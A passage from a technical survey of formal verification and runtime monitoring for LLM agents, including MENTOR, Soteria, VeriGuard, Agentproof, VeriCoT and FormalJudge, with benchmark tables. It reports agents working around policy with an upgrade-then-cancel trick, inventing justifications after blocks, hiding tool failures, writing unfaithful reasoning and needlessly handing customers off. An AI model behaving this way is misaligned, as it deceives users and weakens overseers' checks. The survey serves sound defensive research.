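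The program derives a *strategy template* from this game, which marks two kinds of tools at each position. *Unsafe* tools break a requirement immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. *Progressing* tools bring the agent closer to meeting an outstanding requirement. The agent may call any tool that isn't unsafe, so it doesn't have to follow one fixed sequence.

In the paper's main example, the policy requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 km. It allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason:

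1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call and suggests a distance check.
2. The check returns 700 km, so a flight is permitted.
3. The agent tries to book business class. The template allows a flight booking, but the call violates the constraint on the class.
4. Z3 searches for arguments that satisfy the constraints, and MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy.

If the agent tries to finish without a successful booking, MENTOR blocks the attempt and lists what still needs to be done, up to a preset limit on the number of calls. MENTOR can return guidance as text in the tool's output, a method Anand and colleagues call a *prompt shield*. If it has access to the model's token probabilities, it can also use a *token shield*, which rules out tokens that lead only to unsafe calls and raises the probability of tokens that lead to calls that advance the task.

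The table gives the estimated chance that all five runs of a task succeed, without MENTOR and with its prompt shield. The tasks come from MANTRA, a benchmark by the same researchers.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini: without | GPT-5.4 mini: with | Claude Haiku 4.5: without | Claude Haiku 4.5: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (includes treating patients) | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
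| Retail, adapted from τ²-bench | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline, adapted from τ²-bench | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so chance could explain some of Claude Haiku 4.5's smaller gains. MENTOR also helped on AgentOrca, a benchmark by other researchers, where the figure for the open model Qwen3-8B rose from 37% to 80% on banking tasks.

MENTOR still needs a language model to interpret the user's request and any free-text tool results. On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, the chance of three successful runs in a row was about 80% with GPT-4.1 as the interpreter, but below 10% with small open models. A small model trained for this interpretation reached 60% to 68%.

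A larger limitation is that MENTOR doesn't cover agents that talk with customers during the task, as an airline's service agent does. *PolicyGuide* addresses such conversations by tracking several open requests at once. It reports an average gain of 20 percentage points in the chance of succeeding on all four attempts.

### Why guidance can help where blocking doesn't

A bare denial leaves the agent with the same request and almost the same conversation, so the model is likely to propose the same call or a similar one. In Anand and colleagues' tests with a short business-class flight, AgentSpec's rules correctly blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in 5 runs the agent never booked any flight. MENTOR suggested the economy booking, which complied with the policy and completed the task. If the agent works from a plan that a program has already checked, the plan can supply the next step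 instead.

Guidance also helps with steps that the agent forgets, because MENTOR names what is missing when the agent tries to finish too early.

Plain blocking can still raise the success rate when it prevents a mistake that the agent couldn't undo. The simple airline monitor raised it by 15 percentage points this way. Blocking is most harmful when the monitor is often wrong. With a small Gemma 4 model on the company-operations tasks, the average success rate was 63% without a guard, 39% with DynaGuard, 69% with AgentSpec and 84% with MENTOR's prompt shield.

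### Signs of a badly designed response

Repeated near-identical calls suggest that the agent can't act on the monitor's message or that no call can satisfy the monitor. In one airline run, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it wrongly required the user's confirmation for each one. More retries rarely help. In the 28 of Sah and colleagues' runs that had three straight rejections, the verifier gave the same reason each time, and only one run succeeded. A developer can try the task by hand to see whether any call would pass.

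If the advice is correct and the agent ignores it, the model is probably too weak to use written feedback. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, repeatedly tried to give a patient food despite MENTOR's instruction to check the inventory first. With the token shield, it checked the inventory and treated the patient.

**Long conversations** can mean that the agent is repeating itself or that it has stopped skipping required steps. On the adapted airline tasks, the token shield increased Qwen3-8B's average number of proposed calls from 3.1 to 14.2, while its success rate rose from 46% to 70%. A team should therefore compare conversation length with safe success and look for calls that add no new information.

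When an agent abandons a task, the monitor has often rejected its only idea without offering another, or let it stop with required steps unfinished. Some apparently abandoned tasks are correct refusals, so reviewers need to know the right outcome of each task before counting it as abandoned.

New justifications after a block, such as an urgent reason the user never mentioned, suggest that the agent learned what to claim from the block message and that the monitor accepts the agent's claims without verification.

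**Tasks that succeed only without the monitor** suggest a wrong rule or a misinterpreted request, because a fixed rule that is wrong blocks the correct call on every run. For GPT-5.4 mini on the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, MENTOR raised the chance that all five runs succeed but lowered the chance that at least one does, from 95% to 86%. The chance of at least one success fell in five of the eight comparisons with commercial models. Most of these drops are within the margin of error, but the tasks where they occurred are a good place to look for faulty rules.

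## Checking a whole plan before it starts

Unlike a monitor, a program that has the agent's complete plan can examine steps the agent hasn't proposed yet. Before any tool runs, it can check whether a required later step is missing and whether the agent could get stuck. If a step is blocked, the plan can also supply the next step, which may reduce the verifier tax.

Soteria, the system by He and colleagues, combines a plan check with a monitor. A language model writes the plan, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks it against the rules. If the check fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

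### Plans as states and guarded transitions

A Soteria plan is a graph. Each *state* is a stage of the work, and each *transition* leads to another state and performs at most one action, such as a tool call. A *guard* is a condition on the data collected so far that determines whether the agent may take a transition. The plan ends in an *accepting* state if the agent has completed the task, or in a *halting* state if the agent can't safely continue.

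He and colleagues give a faulty plan for cancelling RES123:

| State | Action | What the verifier knows afterwards | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | Get the record of RES123 | The record contains a booking time | Check age |
| Check age | Compute the hours since booking | hrs is the age of the booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | Whether hrs ≤ 24 | Cancel if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise Not permitted |
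| Cancel | Cancel RES123 | The reservation is cancelled | Done |

The third column comes from guards and *tool contracts*. A contract specifies what must hold before a call (the precondition) and what the tool guarantees afterwards (the postcondition). For each state s, the verifier builds a formula Σ(s) that describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have in that state. A tool call adds its postcondition to the formula, and a guard adds its condition, so Σ(Cancel) includes hrs ≤ 24. If two paths lead to the same state, the verifier can rely only on facts that hold on both.

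Soteria makes three checks:

- **Contracts:** Σ(s) ∧ g → P. The known facts and the guard g must imply the precondition P of the tool that the plan calls.
- **Progress:** Σ(s) → (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ). At least one guard must hold in every possible situation. If the guards were hrs < 24 and hrs > 24, a plan would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old. Σ(s) must also be satisfiable, since otherwise the agent could never reach the state.
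- **Policy:** every path through the plan must satisfy every policy rule.

The faulty plan passes the progress check because its conditions, hrs ≤ 24 and hrs > 24, cover all cases, but it fails the policy check because it never tests whether the customer has flown.

### The condition that fails

To check the policy, the verifier keeps a log of the calls to each tool that a rule mentions, with the step, the arguments and the result. It evaluates the rules on these logs at every final state. Let C be the log of cancellations and F the log of flown-status checks, where "true" means that no flights have been flown. The flown-flight rule becomes:

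∀i < |C| ∃j < |F|: F[j].step < C[i].step ∧ F[j].reservation = C[i].reservation ∧ F[j].result = true

On the path to Done, the plan cancels once and never checks the flown status, so |C| = 1 and |F| = 0. For the cancellation at i = 0, the rule requires a number j with 0 ≤ j < 0. No such number exists, so the condition is false. On the path to Not permitted, C is empty, so the condition holds. Soteria rejects the plan because it rejects any plan with at least one failing path.

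Adding a call to the flown-status tool doesn't fully repair the plan, because the verifier still finds a path on which the tool returns false and the plan cancels. The planner also has to add a guard that leads to Cancel only if the result is true.

A rule that requires a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it, works the same way with the order reversed. If a plan leaves out the reading step, the plan check can reject it before the agent writes anything.

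### From the plan to the run

Long plans are harder for a language model to write correctly, so Soteria keeps a library of verified *sub-plans* for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Each sub-plan has its own contract, and the verifier treats it like a single tool call when it checks the larger plan. In a test on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the planner produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans and in 38 of 60 without them.

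If no attempt passes every check, Soteria uses the plan that passed the most and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't verify. Even when every check passes, the proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts state. If the plan leaves a choice to a language model, such as picking a flight with enough seats, the proof also assumes that the choice will meet a stated condition, which Soteria tests during the run. Plans can't contain loops, so the planner can't write "search until a seat becomes available".

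During the run, Soteria can use the plan in two ways:

- In *guided* mode, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan but may choose any tool. A monitor checks each call against the rules.
- In *strict* mode, the agent may take only the steps that the plan allows at that point. Soteria accepts only fully verified plans in this mode and doesn't need to check each call against the policy rules.

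Suppose the agent is about to cancel RES123 and the customer also asks about RES456. Guided mode lets the agent look up RES456 because doing so breaks no rule, while strict mode blocks the lookup because it isn't in the plan. The experiments by He and colleagues used guided mode.

### Results on 207 tasks

The evaluation used 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, terminals and documents. The researchers wrote 24 rules for the airline tasks, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. Each set took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking formulas that a language model had drafted.

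The evaluation compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three guards: AgentSpec, an LLM judge built with Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks conditions on the agent's behavior during the run. Soteria reached 100% conformance on every benchmark with all four models, while the other methods ranged from 41.9% to 93.0%. The table gives the safe success rate of Soteria and of the best other method in each case, with one attempt per task.

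| Model | Airline: best other | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best other | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best other | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

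The largest gain, for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, has more to do with guidance than with safety. Without a guard, the model often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to an employee instead of making the change. It called the expected tool in only 57% of the tasks that required a change to the data, compared with all of them when it had a plan that named the tool.

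The low Toolathlon scores are based on very few tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 safely completed 8 of 43 with Soteria and 5 without a guard. If violations are ignored, the unguarded agent did better, completing 13 tasks. Many of its violations were skipped precautions. In one example, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash listed some experiment results and wrote a file, which broke three rules about looking at the workspace first and reading the file back afterwards.

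Some of the gaps are also uncertain because they come from single attempts. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, although to save money they allowed only three planning retries. Soteria's average safe success rate was 50.8% (95% confidence interval 46.3 to 55.3), compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec (45.5 to 50.5). The intervals overlap, so for this model there is little evidence that Soteria completes more tasks safely than AgentSpec. Soteria's advantage in conformance was clearer, at 100% compared with 91.2%.

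Soteria is expensive in conversations because it makes a new plan after each customer message. On airline and retail tasks, it cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much per task as the unguarded agent. For Claude Opus 4.6 on airline tasks, the cost rose from $0.32 to $0.80. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan. On those tasks, Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent with every model, partly because the guarded agent wasted fewer steps.

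### Where the full conformance came from

He et al. also tested Soteria on the airline tasks, adding its parts one at a time. The first row of this table comes from their main results.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan and no monitor | 64% | 34% | 58% | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
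| Verified plan | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| The same with the monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verifying plans alone did not produce full conformance. With Gemini 3 Flash, conformance was 58% with verified plans and sub-plans, the same as with no plan. The proof applies to the plan, which the agent can depart from in guided mode. Conformance reached 100% only when the monitor could block calls.

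The experiment doesn't test a monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much the verified plan adds to a monitor. AgentSpec is the closest comparison, but it used a translated version of the rules and let some violations through.

These results are consistent with the survey by Dantas and colleagues, who searched databases up to May 2026 and found no system that gave formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan at the level of the whole task. They rank enforcement over whole plans among the field's most important open problems. Soteria's strict mode comes closer to such a guarantee in principle, because the agent can't leave the verified plan.

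#### What 100% conformance means

He and colleagues report that they corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the 100% means that no run broke the final set of rules. As with Agent-C, the figure largely follows from the design, because the monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used to measure conformance.

Some of the published formulas are still looser than the policy. The cancellation formula leaves out the policy's requirement that insured customers have a health or weather reason. An agent could therefore cancel an insured booking because the customer had found a cheaper flight and still satisfy the formula. The policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the compensation formula accepts either amount in both cases.

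Another gap is that individually permitted steps can combine to break the policy. In one unguarded run, the agent upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it without checking the flown status. He and colleagues describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. The monitor would have required the missing check, but none of the 24 airline formulas forbids the upgrade.

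Because of these gaps, a reviewer should read the rules before relying on a conformance figure. The gaps are not evidence that Soteria's agents made such mistakes in the tests.

### VeriGuard: verifying the checking program

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the program that will check the agent's actions, so it doesn't need a new proof for each request. A language model turns a written safety request into a Python function that returns allow or deny, along with the conditions the function must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or resolves them itself if no user is available, and runs generated tests. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then tries to prove that the function meets its conditions for every permitted input. After a failure, the language model revises the code.

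The approach resembles the Lean verifiers of Bhat and colleagues, and what the proof guarantees again depends on whether the conditions express the policy. VeriGuard can also fail during the run, because a language model reads the agent's inputs and outputs and fills in the function's arguments. Suppose the function correctly denies cancellations after 24 hours. If the language model takes "12 hours" from the customer's message when the record shows 26, the verified function will allow the cancellation.

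The main test used Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents through prompts, tool results and memory. Without a defense, average attack success rates for the four models tested ranged from 50% to 64%. With VeriGuard, no attack succeeded. An LLM judge with the same information also stopped every attack, but average task success was lower, at 40% to 68% compared with 57% to 85% for VeriGuard.

Formal verification probably contributed little to these figures. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one by one with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the generated function alone reduced the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate reached zero before they added formal verification. A proof can still help with inputs that no test covers, but this benchmark couldn't measure that benefit.

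VeriGuard correctly classified all the medical-records requests and 95% to 97% of the web tasks in the two datasets built for GuardAgent. It caught at least 99% of the forbidden web tasks, but 5% to 9% of its denials were wrong.

VeriGuard suits agents whose steps nobody can predict, such as a general assistant or a web agent, if each call can be judged from the facts available at the time. It doesn't check whether the agent will later take a required step.

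### Agentproof: checking a fixed workflow

Some agents follow a workflow that developers set in advance. The language model writes text or chooses a branch at certain points, but it can't add steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks such workflows before deployment. Its program extracts the workflow's graph of steps from code written with any of four common agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK), so developers don't have to describe the workflow again for the verifier.

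Six checks look for faults in the structure:

- an exit that the workflow can never reach
- a step from which no exit is reachable, as in an endless loop
- a step with no next step
- a branching point whose branches have no conditions
- a workflow without human approval
- a tool step that doesn't name its tools

In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so the drafts are never sent. Agentproof reports the path that leads to this dead end. A monitor has nothing to block, because the agent makes no forbidden call.

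The basic approval check requires only that the workflow include a human step somewhere, even if that step is on a different branch from the risky tool. An optional version removes all human steps from the graph and tests whether the risky tool is still reachable. If it is, some path bypasses approval. A company should use this version for irreversible actions.

Agentproof can also check rules about the order of steps. It pairs each step of the workflow with the state of an automaton and explores every reachable pair. However, its rule language has limited ways to express order. Xavier and colleagues give this rule for software releases:

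`tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`

The rule requires approval after a deployment, when the release is already live. The automaton reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before any approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never asks for approval passes.

The researchers tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, each with 5 to 12 steps. It found structural faults in 5 workflows and flagged 10 for having no human step, although some of those 10 were low-risk tasks that may not need one. The researchers included faults on purpose, so these numbers don't indicate how common such faults are in practice. The structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps.

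Agentproof checks every path in the graph, including paths that the branch conditions make impossible, so it can raise false alarms. The researchers didn't measure how many. It can also misread the graph. In LangGraph workflows, it identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss a step called "manager approval".

Agentproof suits workflows with fixed steps, such as document pipelines and approval processes. For an airline, it could verify that every cancellation comes after some human step. But its rules use only the names of tools, not their arguments or results, so it couldn't verify that the agent checked whether the reservation being cancelled had already been flown, or what that check found.

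### When the plan has to change

If a customer changes the request halfway through or a tool fails, how much of the proof still holds depends on what the verifier checked.

A Soteria proof covers only the plan that Dafny checked, so a new plan needs a new check. In He and colleagues' method, the verifier's call logs start empty for each plan. Suppose the agent has confirmed that RES123 has no flown flights, and the customer then asks for a different refund method. A new plan that cancels RES123 would have to repeat the flown-status check to pass, even though the monitor's trace already has the result. Repeating the lookup does little harm, but the empty logs can do more harm by hiding a requirement that the old plan left unmet. If the old plan wrote a file that the agent must still read back, the verifier can't detect this from the new plan alone. Soteria's monitor can, because it keeps the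 earlier calls and checks for unmet requirements at the end of the task.

If the agent departs from the plan in guided mode, Soteria shows it the remaining steps and the monitor keeps checking its calls. If the plan has no suitable alternative, the agent has to work out the next step itself. In strict mode, the agent can't take a step outside the plan.

Agentproof checks a workflow graph, but some frameworks let a running system change that graph by adding agents or altering the permitted transitions. Xavier and colleagues note that the guarantees may then no longer hold unless someone verifies the new graph. The check takes a fraction of a second, so a company could run it after every such change.

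VeriGuard's proof doesn't depend on a plan, so it remains valid when the agent changes its plan. Miculicich and colleagues tested having the agent make a new plan after a violation. When the system only warned the agent and asked for another plan, average task success was 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. When it only stopped the offending tool call, no attack succeeded, but task success was 44.6%. When it did both, no attack succeeded and task success was 63.3%.

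## Where verified verdicts and the agent's own judgement part

An agent and a checker can disagree about the same cancellation. Either may be wrong, and a team can tell what to fix from the cause of the disagreement.

### Four combinations

| The agent judges the cancellation | The checker finds it | Airline case |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Compliant | RES123 is 12 hours old, and a check has shown no flown flights. The agent cancels it |
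| Compliant | In violation | The customer says he booked this morning, and the agent believes him. The record shows that the booking is 26 hours old |
| In violation | Compliant | An insured customer wants to cancel because she has found a cheaper flight. The agent refuses because the policy requires a health or weather reason, but the formal rule leaves out this condition |
| In violation | In violation | The agent reads in the record that the booking is 26 hours old and refuses to cancel. The checker would also deny the call |

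Agreement doesn't prove that the verdict is right, since the agent and the checker may both rely on the same wrong record.

The verified verdict and the agent's own judgement can disagree because of a bad rule, a missing fact or a bad judgement by the agent. Each of these can make either the verdict or the agent stricter than the other.

| Cause | The agent wants to cancel, but the checker denies the call | The agent refuses, but the checker would allow the call |
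|---|---|---|
| Bad rule | The rule accepts only the flown-status tool, but the agent read the same information in the booking record | The rule leaves out the health or weather condition |
| Missing fact | The customer confirmed in an earlier chat that the agent can read and the checker can't | The customer mentions that he has just landed, but the database hasn't recorded the flight yet |
| Bad judgement | The agent takes the customer's word for the booking time | The agent treats a 23-hour-old booking as too old |

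When the agent and the checker disagree, a reviewer can first compare the facts each one used. If the facts differ, the reviewer looks for the more reliable source. If they are the same, the reviewer reads the policy clause and decides whether the error is in the formal rule or in how the agent applied the clause.

A monitor's log contains only the disagreements in which the agent proposed a call. When the agent refuses a request, it proposes no call, so the monitor has nothing to evaluate. To find wrong refusals and missing conditions, a team has to run the checker on the action the customer asked for.

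Elkoussy and Perez measured a similar disagreement between a rule and an LLM judge. Three models answered questions about where a function or class is defined in a collection of Python code. The rule required every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in a tool result. The judge read the whole trace and decided whether it supported every claim. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but mainly because both rejected most answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09.

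The published totals imply that the rule and the judge agreed on accepting about 2.5% of answers and rejecting about 75%. The rule alone accepted about 18.5%, and the judge alone about 4%. The rule therefore rejected about six in ten of the answers that the judge accepted, so the numbers don't support Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. Refusals probably explain many of the cases that only the rule accepted, since an answer that names nothing satisfies the rule automatically.

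### The same action for different reasons

Suppose two agents each check RES123, find that it is 12 hours old with no flown flights, and cancel it. One cancels because the booking meets both conditions. The other cancels because the customer is angry, and it would have cancelled whatever the check showed. Their traces are identical, so any checker that uses only the trace must give both the same verdict.

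If an angry customer asks to cancel a 26-hour-old booking, the first agent refuses. The second proposes the cancellation, and a monitor with the right rule blocks it. But if he asks for something that no rule covers, such as a misleading statement in a letter to his insurer, nothing stops the second agent. A record of compliant actions is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will behave outside the rules.

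This is one reason to check the agent's reasoning as well. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A program can check whether these steps follow from each other.

### VeriCoT: checking each step of the reasoning

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a system that translates written reasoning into logic and tests it with the solver Z3. For each step, VeriCoT does the following:

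1. **Translation.** A language model writes the step as a formula, using the vocabulary of earlier steps and adding new terms if necessary. If this fails repeatedly, the step counts as *untranslatable*.
2. **Contradiction.** The solver tests whether the statements accepted so far imply the opposite of the step. If they do, the step is a *contradiction*.
3. **Entailment.** The solver tests whether the accepted statements imply the step. If they do, VeriCoT accepts it.
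4. **Premises.** If the accepted statements imply neither the step nor its opposite, a language model looks for missing premises in the question, the source documents or common sense. VeriCoT keeps those that are consistent with the accepted statements and tests entailment again. If the step still doesn't follow, it is *ungrounded*.

An LLM judge can then review the premises. It decides whether the text supports each premise taken from a document and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable.

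In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. One step in the reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. With the benefit rule as a further premise, the solver can derive that Charlie qualifies.

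Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the reasoning had given Charlie's age as "at most 15". But the premise implies only that he is at most 18, so he could still be 15 or younger, and the solver should find the step ungrounded. The difference matters for correcting the reasoning, because an ungrounded step may only need more evidence, while a contradiction means that something is wrong.

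The main test used reasoning written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter contains small sets of facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and SARA concerns tax law. The fourth column is calculated from the published figures.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers when it failed | Correct answers overall |
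|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

Passing VeriCoT's check was a good sign that an answer was correct on ProofWriter, where the facts and rules are already explicit. On biomedical questions, passing had little bearing on whether the answer was correct. Most correct answers on BioASQ and SARA had reasoning that failed the check, usually because VeriCoT found a step ungrounded. A monitor that blocked every action with unverified reasoning would therefore stop most correct actions on similar tasks.

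Feng and colleagues also gave the model the errors and asked it to revise its reasoning. With the better of two variants on each dataset, the share that passed verification rose by an average of 12.3 percentage points. But with the basic version of this feedback, the share of correct answers fell by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. The revisions mostly made the reasoning easier to verify and had little effect on the answers.

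#### A valid step from a false premise

Suppose an airline agent reasons as follows:

1. The customer booked RES123 12 hours ago.
2. A booking meets the age limit if it is at most 24 hours old.
3. Therefore RES123 meets the age limit.

In logical form, the premises are age(RES123) = 12 and ∀r: age(r) ≤ 24 → MeetsLimit(r). Together they imply MeetsLimit(RES123), so the solver accepts the conclusion. But the 12 hours came from the customer's message, and the booking record shows 26.

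VeriCoT finds the contradiction only if the record is among the statements it has already accepted. It looks for premises that support a step, so it may rely on the customer's message and never use the record. An LLM judge could also approve the premise, because it appears in the message. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't guarantee that the premises are correct. A monitor that takes the booking time from the database would deny this cancellation without examining the reasoning.

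### A formal judge that ignores the explanation

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also combines a language model with a solver, but it checks only the agent's actions and not its reasoning. A language model breaks the task's requirements into small factual questions, most of them yes-or-no. Ordinary code answers the questions it can from structured data, and the language model answers the rest from the relevant part of the trace. The system then writes the requirements in Dafny, and Z3 checks whether the answers satisfy them.

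In one example, a user asks an agent for a trip to Paris on an $800 budget and says that if it books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that starts on March 15. The $750 total is within budget, but the hotel stay starts a day early, so the solver reports a violation. An LLM judge might miss the one-day difference.

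The example also contains a translation error. Its formula requires the hotel stay to start *on or after* the arrival date, so a stay that starts on March 18 would satisfy it and leave the traveller without a room for two nights.

#### Comparison with LLM judges

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on runs by seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The benchmarks were Agent-SafetyBench, VitaBench (food delivery, local services and travel) and Deceivers, which tests whether agents admit that a tool failed. The table shows the published accuracy averaged over the seven agents.

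| Method | Agent-SafetyBench | VitaBench | Deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| LLM judge with a structured version of the trace | 65.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
| LLM judge that writes Python checks | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge did best for every agent on every benchmark. The paper gives an average improvement of 16.6%. The published results imply a lead of about 18 percentage points over the simple judge and 11 over the judge that writes Python.

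These accuracies mostly measure agreement with other language models. According to the main text, the correct labels came from a vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but according to the appendix, the VitaBench labels came from Claude Opus 4.5 alone, which also served as the judge. If that model misunderstands a requirement, the same mistake can appear in both the label and the verdict, and the verdict is then counted as correct.

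For Deceivers, the appendix describes labels based on the design of the experiment. The researchers broke the agent's tools and counted a run as deceptive if the agent gave a substantive answer without mentioning the problem. One of FormalJudge's rules is almost the same definition:

tool error ∧ substantive answer ∧ ¬problem disclosed → deceptive

The simple judge only had to decide whether the agent was "honest or deceptive". In one run, the agent failed to open a briefing on media ethics but wrote a detailed memo as if it had read the briefing. The simple judge called this honest, while FormalJudge established the three facts and called it deceptive. A precise definition of deception clearly helps, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the solver.

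Zhou and colleagues argue that the judge with Python did worse because Python code gives no proof for all possible inputs, but the narrow questions and ready-made rules probably account for more of the difference. Once the facts of a finished run are fixed, evaluating a formula takes a few comparisons, which Python can do just as reliably.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining errors come mainly from the language model. It can leave out a requirement when translating the policy, or answer one of the small questions wrongly. For instance, it may have to decide whether an agent that ends a confident memo with "some details may be incomplete" has disclosed that it couldn't open the file. The solver accepts the model's yes or no without checking it.

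### Standards without a definite boundary

Some facts are hard to establish because the policy's words don't settle every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but less clearly covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguished a word's *core* of settled meaning from a *penumbra* of debatable cases, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature of general words *open texture*. A longer definition of "vehicle" would settle the cases it lists, but an unlisted case, such as an electric scooter, would eventually come up.

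Lon Fuller objected in 1958 that even a clear case depends on the rule's purpose. A working military truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal as a memorial is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out. A formula such as Vehicle(x) → ¬Enter(x) cannot express this doubt.

Policies for agents contain many such words. For example, an airline might promise to refund "reasonable" hotel costs after it cancels a flight. A team can handle "reasonable" in three ways.

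| Method | Example | What the monitor can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold | Refund at most $150 per night | The amount is within the limit | It rejects a $160 room when every cheaper hotel is full, and accepts a $150 room in a town where rooms cost $60 |
| Model-judged predicate with a stated error rate | A language model reads the receipt and the circumstances | The model judged the cost reasonable | Individual mistakes, and error rates that may not apply to unusual cases |
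| Human decision | An employee approves the refund | An authorized employee approved this amount | Delay, cost and differences between employees |

Replacing a vague term with a numeric threshold makes the verdict exact, but it also changes the policy. The policy's owner should therefore choose the number, and customers should know about it if it affects what they can claim. Thresholds suit "as soon as possible" better than "reasonable", because elapsed time can be measured. "Notify the customer within 15 minutes" is easy to check, but an agent that could have sent the message immediately can now wait 14 minutes and still comply.

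A model-judged predicate needs separate error rates for wrong approvals and wrong rejections, because the two mistakes have different consequences. Suppose tests show that a model approves 4% of unreasonable claims and rejects 6% of reasonable ones. Of 1,000 claims, 50 of them unreasonable, it would wrongly approve 2 and wrongly reject 57. If employees review every rejection, they see 105 claims instead of 1,000, and about 2 unreasonable claims get paid.

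These rates are meaningful only where people agree on the right answer. If two experienced employees disagree about a claim, a test can show only that the model agreed with one of them, not that it was wrong. A team should measure the model on clear cases, report separately how often people disagree, and send debatable claims to a person.

A formal rule can also include a human decision, as in "no refund above $300 without an employee's approval". The monitor can then prove that an employee approved the refund, but not that the employee was right. A predicate's name should therefore describe only what was established, such as "employee approved cost" rather than "cost is reasonable".

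### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the action

Employees and LLM judges who review an action may rely on the agent's explanation, and VeriCoT checks the explanation itself. The explanation helps only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what led to the action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer by a path that bypasses the text. If an agent cancelled a booking because the customer insisted, and then wrote a valid argument from the policy that had no influence on its decision, VeriCoT would accept the argument.

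Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The paper cites earlier figures of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

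The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged *sycophancy* hints, which exploit a model's tendency to adopt answers that users suggest, in 53.9% of cases. These hints are the closest parallel to a customer who pushes for a cancellation. But multiple-choice questions are unlike tool calls, and three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

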